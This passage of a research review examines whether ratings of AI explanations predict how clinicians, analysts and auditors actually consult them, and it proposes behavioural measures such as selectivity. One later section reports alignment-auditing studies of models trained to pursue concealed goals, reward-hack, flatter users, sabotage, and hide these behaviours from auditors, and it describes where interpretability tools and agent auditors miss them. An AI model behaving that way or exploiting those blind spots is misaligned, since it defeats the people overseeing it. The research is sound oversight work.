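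Ratings may work better for comparing explanation formats than for comparing people, because they depend so much on who gives them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared clinicians' ratings of three kinds of explanation for predictions about which patients needed hospital care. No pair of clinicians reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 for any kind of explanation, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over sixty people partly cancels out such differences in standards or taste.

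Three formats are still too few to show that better-rated explanations generally have more influence. Even if ratings and acceptance were unrelated, they would rank three formats in the same order one time in six. The order can also be reversed, as in the experiment on the fat content of meals, where people making real decisions preferred the explanations that were worse at exposing the AI's errors.

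The explanations also differed in content. Doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment saw a list of measurements that some found implausible, while the clinicians ordering blood products saw reasons written in medical terms. Ratings can predict which clinicians an explanation influences only if it influences some of them.

Clinicians' decisions may also influence their ratings, just as use may influence ratings in surveys about ordinary software. If clinicians rate the system after making their decisions, those who have just moved most of the way to the AI's answer have a reason to call it trustworthy.

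### Confidence and accuracy

Explanations can also change how doctors feel about their own decisions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026.

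Each participant saw twelve photographs of skin conditions and judged each one with and without an AI's help. The physicians had to name the disease, while the public only had to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Depending on the group, the AI gave its prediction and confidence level either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

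The physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps and with written explanations, and it rose most with written explanations. But accuracy rose least with written explanations. The share of cases in which a physician's first choice was correct rose by 17.7 percentage points with them and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that written explanations reduced the gain in accuracy. Still, a format can raise confidence the most without a matching advantage in accuracy, as written explanations did here.

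With written explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), while without AI, confidence and accuracy were barely related (0.08). The explanations therefore did not necessarily make physicians confident regardless of whether they were right. The link between confidence and accuracy was stronger with written explanations than with the other formats, even when the AI was wrong.

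The public did worse. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, written explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had a written explanation. A rating based on how sure the explanation made them feel would have been misleading when they needed to catch an error.

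Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and concluded that expertise protected them. But the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI would score the same. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did in the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps.

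Researchers can easily go from ratings to claims about use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses, but not their diagnostic accuracy. The researchers wrote that this demonstrated clinicians' willingness to adopt the system, although higher trust and confidence in an experiment are not the same as adoption.

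The explanations may still have helped, as the favourable ratings suggested. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to their experience. Together, the two studies suggest that a highly rated explanation can help clinicians even if one experiment does not detect the benefit.

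Clinicians' behaviour can also vary widely even when their average ratings are good. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they used an AI system for treating sepsis. Explanations made them see the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions. Yet some ignored the AI in every decision, while others accepted at least part of every recommendation.

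Researchers have measured clinicians' opinions of explanations much more often than their effect on safety. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 studies that explicitly assessed trust, 24 of which reported an improvement. Only six studies assessed safety; two reported that explanations improved it, and two reported that they made it worse.

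## How often explanations are consulted in working systems

In the antibiotic experiment, clinicians opened an explanation 9% of the time when one was available, but they were judging written cases. There is less evidence from working systems, and much of it measures consultation only indirectly, through whether people want explanations, whether they click on alerts or what they tell interviewers they usually do.

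### Wanting an explanation

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied software that people already used and that adapted to them. They chose "low-cost" systems, presumably meaning ones whose mistakes do little harm. The 21 people they interviewed tended to see viewing an explanation as more trouble than it was likely to be worth, and could sometimes understand a system without one. In a two-week diary study that followed, 14 people wanted an explanation in 7% of their entries.

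The 7% figure measures wanting an explanation, not consulting one. People might open fewer explanations than they want because opening one takes effort, or they might open more because a visible button makes them curious. The figure is also a poor guide to what overseers want, because more is at stake in their decisions.

*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, by Lim and Dey, describes an app that used a phone's sensors to infer whether its owner was free to talk, and that let users ask questions such as "Why?" and "What if?". Lim and Dey decided against releasing it for everyday use, partly because it would have been harder to follow what people did and why. Instead, an experimenter accompanied each participant around a university campus, described an incident such as a phone ringing loudly in the library, and asked the participant to use the app to find out what had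 happened. This shows how people use explanations when asked to investigate, but not how often they would do so unprompted. A thesis on the same kind of software, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, concludes that people are willing to use well-designed explanations, but this conclusion also leaves open how often they would use them.

### Reasons beside recommended documents

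The largest study of explanations in everyday use comes from office.com, the website where people open their Microsoft Office documents. The site recommends documents and gives a short reason for each, for instance that a colleague has commented on it. Xu, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding User Behavior For Document Recommendation*, analysed the logs of about 800,000 users. They also ran a two-week experiment on a tenth of the users, in which the site chose the reason for each document at random from the four most suitable.

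People were less likely to click on a document when the site reminded them that they had opened it before than when it gave other reasons, perhaps because the reminder told them so little. The choice of reason therefore affected what people did, but this doesn't show how often they consulted the reasons. The reason was always on the page, so nobody had to open it, and the logs can't show who read it. The logs also can't show how much difference the reasons made overall, because every user was shown one. Xu and colleagues didn't include a group without reasons because they feared making the site worse for those users. Two earlier field studies that they cite, at an online shop and a music service, likewise counted how often people clicked on or played what the system recommended.

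When a document had been both shared and commented on, people were more likely to open it from the recommendations if the label mentioned the comment. Without the random choice, the logs might have misled a developer into concluding that mentioning comments was a mistake. When people opened a recommended document, they often reached it by another route, such as a link in an email. They did this most often with documents labelled as having a colleague's comment, and least often with those labelled as shared. This pattern apparently arose from differences between the documents, not the labels.

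When the site displayed a recommendation for the document a person was about to open, the person still opened it another way 26.6% of the time, out of habit or because they hadn't noticed the recommendation. An explanation that is always on an overseer's screen could also go unnoticed.

### Alerts that doctors had to open

Family doctors' software provides something closer to a consultation rate. Many practices have decision support systems, which compare a patient's record with clinical guidelines and raise an alert if the care seems to fall short. In some of these systems, the doctor must click to read the advice. Most are not AI in the current sense, and a click opens the advice along with any reasons for it. Doctors can't read those reasons without opening the advice, so the click rate is an upper limit on how often they consult them.

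*Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* describes a trial in which a notification appeared 3,848 times over nine months. Doctors clicked on it 188 times, or 5%. They agreed to follow the advice 32 times and dismissed it 44 times. Use was highest in the first month and then declined steadily, so a trial of a few weeks would have overestimated long-term use. Some doctors never clicked, while others opened nearly every notification. These differences are large enough that a researcher who had each doctor's rating of the system could have tested whether ratings predict use.

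The rate was far lower in a Dutch system called NHGDoc. For *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention*, Lugtenberg, Pasveer and colleagues (2015) collected a year of server data from 229 general practices and sent a questionnaire to the staff. The table compares the answers of the 112 doctors who replied with the server data, which also cover nurses and practices that did not reply.

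| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctors who agreed that decision support systems are useful sources of advice | 80% |
| Doctors who agreed that using them improves patient care | 78% |
| Doctors who found them difficult to fit into daily practice | 60% |
| Doctors who said they used NHGDoc's alerts at least sometimes | 49% |
| Alerts that staff opened, according to the server | 0.35% |

Staff opened about 0.35% of alerts, or one in 286, and use did not rise over the year. Fewer than 2% of staff switched off any of the system's topics, so most seem to have left the alerts on and ignored them. The doctors who said they used the alerts "sometimes" may still have been accurate. A doctor who received 100 alerts a week (an invented figure) and opened them at that rate would open one about every three weeks, which she might well describe as "sometimes".

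The 0.35% figure may make the doctors look more negligent than they were. The system checked a patient's record whenever someone opened it, even if the patient had come about something else, so many alerts probably appeared when nobody had a reason to read them. Staff complained that there were too many alerts, that some were irrelevant and that the system took extra time. The favourable answers also concerned decision support in general, not NHGDoc, and answers to such general questions are poor predictors of a specific act. Still, a hospital would not have predicted the last row of the table from the first two alone.

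Doctors open more material when they need it for their task. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* describes a tool that organises a patient's record into overviews, with links to the original clinical notes. Physicians who used it to summarise complex cases clicked on 252 links in 87 reviews, or 2.9 per review. The average per case ranged from 0.9 to 5.8 links. Checking the notes behind an overview resembles checking the sources behind an AI's answer. However, these physicians had been asked to study the record, and a busy overseer might read only the overview. Spillner and colleagues suspect, from their own experience with language models, that people often notice that an answer cites a source without paying much attention to what the source contains. They ask whether people treat explanations the same way.

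### What clinicians say about sepsis alerts

At some hospitals, AI has replaced the older rules. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had worked for at least six months with TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis. When TREWS raises an alert, it prompts the clinician to confirm or dismiss the diagnosis on a page that also lists the patient's measurements. A star marks those that contributed most to the alert. The software identifies them by replacing each measurement with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changes.

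Clinicians at five hospitals entered an assessment for 89% of 31,591 alerts. According to Henry and colleagues, users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. But the interviewees had little time to explore features such as the stars. They also did not expect that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decision, so in the cost-benefit model they put q near zero. Some wrongly believed that the system only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. The interviewees had come to trust the system from watching how it behaved with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations and from published evidence.

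So hospital staff can use an AI system heavily and still mostly skip its explanations. However, this evidence comes from what clinicians said in interviews, and nobody observed how often they looked at the stars. The interviews also took place at a single hospital, with people who had agreed to talk about the system, so clinicians who ignored it may be missing.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They concluded that explanations help establish trust at first but matter less once clinicians are familiar with a tool and confident in its predictions. Interviewees thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff. One nurse, while suggesting a design, stopped to ask "even do you want the explanation?", and seven of the 14 interviewees wanted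 explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

This is a forecast rather than a report of experience, because none of the 14 clinicians reported having used an AI-driven tool at work. They were reacting to a prototype of a system that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. It displayed explanations from two methods, which sometimes gave different reasons for the same alert. The clinicians did not mind much as long as the alert was accurate, and it was accurate in every example they saw. An overseer who cares mainly about whether the alert is right may have little interest in the reasons. But these interviews can't show what she would do after a run of false alarms, when the reasons might help her decide which alerts to believe.

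### How use changes with experience

People who are new to a system may open far more explanations than they will later. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports on 24 people who tried a tutoring program in a laboratory and could ask why it had given them a hint. On average, they opened an explanation for three quarters of their hints, fifteen times the rate for the stroke-prevention notifications. Most rated the explanations favourably. Novelty may be one reason for the high rate, but the participants were also there to learn, had no patients waiting and knew that an eye tracker was recording them.

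Use of explanations can fall because they have failed or because they have succeeded, and reading times would look much the same in either case. Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three fraud analysts after their experiment. One said that analysts would stop using explanations that made no sense, and that this made reviewing much faster. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them, but expected to speed up as trust in them grew.

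Experience may also affect some kinds of explanation more than others. *ConvXAI* (2023) presents a system that answers researchers' questions about an AI's comments on their writing. In their second task, participants asked much less often, or not at all, for general information such as what data the model had learned from. But seven of the eight people in one comparison used counterfactual explanations most often, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different verdict. The second task may have called for different help. It would also make sense for general questions to decline first, since a person has to learn only once what data a model was trained on, while the reasons differ for each output.

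An overseer's knowledge of a model can also go out of date. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), a study at the Dutch bank Rabobank, points out that banks constantly retrain their fraud models, so the explanations for alerts change as well. An analyst who stopped reading explanations because she knew how the model worked may be wrong about it after an update. Her low consultation rate, though sensible before, would then be risky.

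### Why ratings and openings remain unconnected

No published study appears to have linked individual overseers' ratings of an explanation to how often they later opened it in live work. The Rabobank researchers collected ratings but not data on later use. Four fraud analysts each spent a single session trying a dashboard with SHAP scores and similar past cases. They rated its usefulness at an average of 5.64 out of 7 on a questionnaire based on Davis's. The researchers expected the dashboard to help most with alerts about which an analyst had no strong intuition. To test this, they would have had to leave the dashboard with the analysts and record when they used it.

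In many systems, users never open an explanation, either because it is always on screen or because the system doesn't provide one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments with fraud analysts, some of which used a test system connected to real review work. A chart of feature scores and a list of written reasons appear beside every case, so the log records each decision, the analyst's confidence and the time, but no openings. In the child-protection office described in *Better Together?* (2025), staff deciding whether to investigate a family saw a risk score for each child but no explanation of why it was high or low. One member of the team, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores for everyone at the meeting. Even if the tool had offered explanations, its log would have recorded one person's click for a decision that several people made.

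Some systems require a click to show advice but don't record it. *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care* (Heselmans, Delvaux and colleagues, 2020) reports a year-long trial of a Belgian system whose advice doctors had to click to read. The researchers logged some of the doctors' later actions, such as asking for more details or switching off a reminder, but not the click that opened the advice. They concluded that use was low, and the system did not improve diabetes care. Yet all but one of the physicians they interviewed were satisfied with it. Practices that stopped using the system also left the trial, so the interviews at the end probably missed the least satisfied doctors.

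Where logs exist, they usually belong to the company that runs the software. Five of the seven researchers in the office.com study worked at Microsoft, and outsiders could hardly have done the study without them. The Dutch researchers received server data every month with the practices' consent. They had ratings and data on how often explanations were opened from largely the same practices, but they analysed both as group totals. To link the two, they would have had to identify who gave each rating and who made each click, and staff may object to a record of which advice they ignored.

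*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported some method of explanation, but few of them connected the explanations to what clinicians did.

### What logs miss

Clicks are an imperfect measure of reading. In another laboratory study of tutoring hints, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), some participants saw the first page of an explanation automatically and others had to open it. Eye tracking suggested that both groups paid similar attention to what they saw, but a click log would have missed the first group's reading. In the TREWS records, a count of page visits would have overstated interest in the stars, because clinicians visited that page to enter their assessments.

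Timestamps give some indication of whether people read what they open. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care staff had opened. Staff went straight on to the patient's record after 208 of them (34%). They did so for about half of the alerts that recommended a drug or a test, but for only 28% of those that just gave information. Otherwise, the alert typically stayed on the screen for 15 seconds, which is long enough to read a short message or to glance at it and then do something else.

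A click also doesn't show why someone opened the explanation. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), people used a tool for judging whether an algorithm was fair, and could hover over or click on parts of it for explanations. How often they did so was unrelated to how well they understood the tool. Some were curious, while others were confused and looking for help, and the log didn't record which. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, people lived with an AI that adjusted settings to suit their preferences and listed every change on a page. Two of them read the page to check whether the AI was behaving as they expected. Two others looked only to see whether it had recorded their own instructions. All four would count as having consulted the page, but only the first two were checking the AI.

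Finally, a log can't show what people have learned from explanations, as in the pension experiment. One doctor may stop opening them because she knows that the software overreacts to a fast pulse in patients who have just exercised. A colleague who gave up on them after a week without benefiting would have the same consultation rate. To tell the two apart, the hospital would have to compare their decisions in cases where the software is wrong.

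## Use of interpretability tools by people and agents auditing AI models

The overseers described so far check an AI system's outputs case by case. An auditor examines the model itself, often before its release, for unwanted tendencies such as flattering users or pursuing a concealed goal. The auditor may be a person or an AI agent (a language model that can run tools and choose its next step). Researchers call the explanation tools used in these audits interpretability tools.

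A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, into features that each tend to be active when a particular subject comes up. An auditor can read short descriptions of the active features and look for subjects that nothing in the conversation explains. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent using interpretability tools on a model with a hidden goal began to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed that it did.

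### Data scientists who trusted the charts

An older study shows how people can misuse such tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some had SHAP charts, and the others had a generalized additive model. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a chart can show each contribution exactly.

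The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as carelessly written software might do to fill in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in the model's predictions at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and decided that it made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

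Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for release. For each type of chart, no more than 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores meant.

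Participants who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But a developer could not have told the real charts from the scrambled ones by comparing the explanations' average ratings. The fraud analysts described earlier did notice irrelevant explanations, perhaps because they knew their own cases well.

The study can't show whether data scientists would choose to use these tools, because the researchers supplied the tools and asked questions that required using them. Even so, two of the 11 participants made little use of their tool after finding its explanations unclear or lacking in detail.

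### A hidden goal to find

Audits of language models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows everything that is wrong with a real model. To create a known problem, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training was graded, and to conceal that goal. Four research teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

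Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team cannot repeat the task once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the goal. However, Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

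### Thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models. They took 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of a language model to show each one, making 56 models. The versions differed in how they learned the behaviour (from example conversations or from documents describing it) and in how they learned not to confess to it.

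The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any matched. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
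|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside any conversation | About 35% |
| Text completion with a helper model that writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| User simulation, with a helper: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper: the auditor's side writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
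| Honesty steering: altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools used the audited model's replies rather than its internals. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, collected the replies and passed them all to the agent. Like text completion, user simulation and prefilling gave no advantage over chat without the helper model.

Five of the extra tools, including honesty steering, worked on the model's internals. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. The four tools other than honesty steering average about 39%, a little better than chat alone.

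The tools helped much more in some cases than they did on average. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

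### Why good tools did not help

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool's output separately. They asked an AI judge whether the output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour, and asked another model to guess the behaviour from the output alone. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They collected no user ratings, so the gap is between the quality of a tool's output and how much the agent uses and benefits from the tool. They suggest three causes for the gap.

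Agents often used the tools too little. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never called it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post that agents often called even a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Agents also chose some calls poorly. Those that could prefill the model's response often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

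Infrequent use can't fully explain the text completion tool's weak results. If the agents that never called it did as well as agents with chat alone, the overall average implies that those that did call it succeeded only about 33% of the time. They may have called it mainly when the model was hard to audit, but there is no sign that merely getting agents to call the tool would have helped. The version with a helper also produced better and more varied prompts.

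Other agents failed to tell useful evidence from noise. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as a wish for self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort investigating those faults. An overseer who consults a tool often could make the same mistake and become less likely to find a problem the more she relies on it.

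Agents also saw relevant evidence without working out what it meant. For example, one model wrote programs that passed known tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. The AI judge had an easier task because it had been told the hidden behaviour and only had to recognise evidence for it.

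### What tool calls can measure

Tool use is unusually easy to study in agents because software records every tool call, what the tool returned and what the agent did next. Researchers can also start hundreds of runs from the same point and make the tool available in only some of them. A similar study of hospital staff would require months of data and everyone's consent.

A tool call, like a click, doesn't show that the output affected the agent's conclusion. The AuditBench records also can't measure selectivity, because every model in the set has something for an auditor to find.

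The results may not apply to people either. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't, for instance in keeping track of a long investigation, which makes them a weaker guide to what would help human auditors. The AuditBench agent could write 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and tool outputs did not count towards that limit, whereas a human auditor would have to spend time reading them. People might therefore use the tools even less, although an experienced auditor might also know better when a tool was worth opening.

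Newer agents are much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help with their tools. However, a later study with stronger models suggests that capability alone may not remove the need for help.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. For example, when asked to explain a program, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

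The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent saw the original conversation and, in some conditions, could call one of three tools up to five times: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. The tools sometimes changed the agents' answers for the better, but these gains were offset by cases in which a tool misled the agent or missed what mattered. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Karvonen and colleagues in concluding that current tools of this kind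 give agents no clear gains.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Outputs from natural-language autoencoders explicitly described a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Planted behaviour is easier to spot because it often appears in the activations as a subject absent from the prompt. A tool's success at finding planted goals may therefore poorly predict its usefulness on ordinary models.

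This test was also limited because the agent could only read the model's internals, not alter them, and because an auditor with access to the model could change the prompt and see what happened. Auditors most need interpretability tools when they can't run such a check. The result is a bad sign for the tools in those harder cases, but it isn't conclusive. Like AuditBench, the study measured performance and collected no user ratings.

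### Assessments before release

Anthropic has used interpretability tools to assess new models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using natural-language autoencoders before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One part of each autoencoder describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the description can still contain false statements.

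An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can check that directly, but signs of this suspicion appeared more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

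Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions can include false details, such as a king the text never mentions, so they look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check their conclusions by other methods. They also tested the tool on the model from the 2025 auditing exercise. In this test, agents with the tool were better at finding the cause of the model's behaviour than agents without it.

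The published evidence for the tool comes from examples and a planted goal, not from auditors' ratings. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four of the examples and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. But three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the autoencoders, so they had little reason to play down the tool's value.

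Successful examples also don't show how often auditors consulted a tool and learned nothing, or had it available but didn't use it. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 used interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

Auditors can sometimes find serious problems without looking at a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company's work and on harmless ones. An AI agent tested the models and summarised its findings, and a human auditor then told the two kinds apart. The agent's summary missed some of the saboteurs, but the auditor caught them by reading individual conversations the agent had scored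 as suspicious.

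## Behavioural measures of consultation and benefit

Software can record each time a doctor opens an explanation panel, just as AuditBench recorded each time an agent called a tool. This count means little on its own, so the six measures below relate it to the number of cases, the AI's errors, the doctor's decisions or the time spent reading.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | How it can mislead |
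|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | Openings ÷ opportunities | A log of openings and of cases where the explanation was available | Counts habit and idle clicks as use |
| Selectivity | Consultation rate when the AI is wrong − rate when it is right | The same log, plus the truth about each case | Is zero for someone who opens every explanation |
| Adjusted reading time | Seconds open ÷ seconds needed to read the explanation | Times of opening and closing, and the explanation's length | Keeps rising while the panel is open and nobody is reading |
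| Decision change | Decisions changed after opening ÷ openings | The decision just before and just after opening | Counts changes for the worse |
| Persistence | Consultation rate in a later month ÷ rate in the first month | Several months of logs | Falls when people have learned what the explanations teach |
| Willingness to pay | The highest price, in money or seconds, at which someone would still take the explanation | Bids with real consequences | Depends on guessing what the explanation will contain |

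A case counts as one opening even if the doctor presses the button three times, so the consultation rate can't exceed 100%.

The consultation rate and willingness to pay come from published studies, while selectivity is a new proposal. Researchers already record reading times, changes of decision and trends in use. The new proposals also include adjusting reading time for the explanation's length, linking changes of decision to the opening of an explanation, and expressing persistence as a ratio.

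### Two tools and 1,000 cases

In an invented example, a hospital tries two explanation tools on comparable sets of 1,000 cases, and the AI gets 100 wrong in each set.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Openings | 300 | 120 |
| Consultation rate | 30% | 12% |
| Openings when the AI was wrong (100 cases) | 30 (30%) | 60 (60%) |
| Openings when the AI was right (900 cases) | 270 (30%) | 60 (6.7%) |
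| Selectivity | 0 points | 53.3 points |

Staff consulted tool B on 60 of the AI's errors and tool A on 30. Tool A still has the higher rating, and staff open it two and a half times as often, so a hospital that knew only the ratings and the frequency of use would buy tool A.

Suppose that opening an explanation of a wrong output exposes the error half the time. Staff then catch 15 errors with tool A and 30 with tool B. At 20 seconds per explanation, they spend 100 minutes reading A's explanations and 40 minutes reading B's.

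The consultation rate favours tool A because the AI is usually right. Nine out of ten openings of tool A were in cases with no error to find, and the rate counts these the same as openings in cases with an error. The rating could favour A for a similar reason. Staff using tool A mostly read explanations of correct outputs, which tend to sound sensible, while half of the explanations they read with tool B were for incorrect outputs.

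Selectivity doesn't show which tool is better either. If A's explanations exposed an error more than twice as often as B's, staff would catch more errors with A. A doctor who opens every explanation has a selectivity of zero, but she sees the explanation for all 100 errors and spends about five and a half hours reading. The hospital should look at both rates as well as the difference between them. Selectivity also leaves out a benefit of opening explanations when the AI is right, since a doctor about to override a correct recommendation may read the reasons and change her mind.

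Selectivity partly measures the overseer. The doctor doesn't know in advance which of the AI's outputs are wrong, so she can only respond to clues, such as a recommendation that conflicts with her own judgment. If she disagrees with 60% of the AI's errors and 6.7% of its correct outputs, and opens the panel whenever she disagrees, she will produce tool B's figures even if the panel is blank. To learn anything about the tools from selectivity, the hospital has to compare them using similar staff and similar cases.

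In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people checking factual claims could look at the evidence behind an AI's verdict. They looked less often when they also had a written explanation, but they relied on the evidence when that explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A low consultation rate for one aid can therefore mean that people already got their answer from another.

Estimates of selectivity are also imprecise when errors are rare. With 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for tool B runs from about 44 to 63 points, if the cases are independent. With 200 cases and 20 errors, the interval would extend about 22 points either side of the estimate.

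### Establishing which outputs were wrong

Calculating selectivity requires knowing which of the AI's outputs were wrong. One way is to plant test cases with known answers, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did in their maze experiments. In the main test on easier mazes, six of the AI's thirty suggestions were wrong, at random positions, so participants could not learn where to expect them.

A hospital could do the same with past patients by pairing some of their records with a wrong recommendation. The software would have to reveal the test as soon as the doctor had decided, before anyone acted on the decision. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because staff may spot crude mistakes but miss the subtle ones the AI makes.

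Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 real cases, adding 100 planted errors raises its apparent error rate from 1% to 10%. Staff who notice will open more explanations than usual. Planting a few errors a week for several months would affect their behaviour less.

The other way to judge whether the AI was right is to wait for the outcome. A lender eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since some borrowers with a true default risk of 5% will default.

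A hospital that counted only the errors its staff reported would badly distort the result. With tool A, staff caught 15 errors by reading the explanation. If the hospital knew about only those errors, it would conclude that staff had opened the explanation for 100% of errors and 29% of other cases. Selectivity would appear to be 71 points instead of zero. To avoid this, independent experts could review a random sample of all cases, including those in which the doctor accepted the AI's answer.

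### Time spent reading

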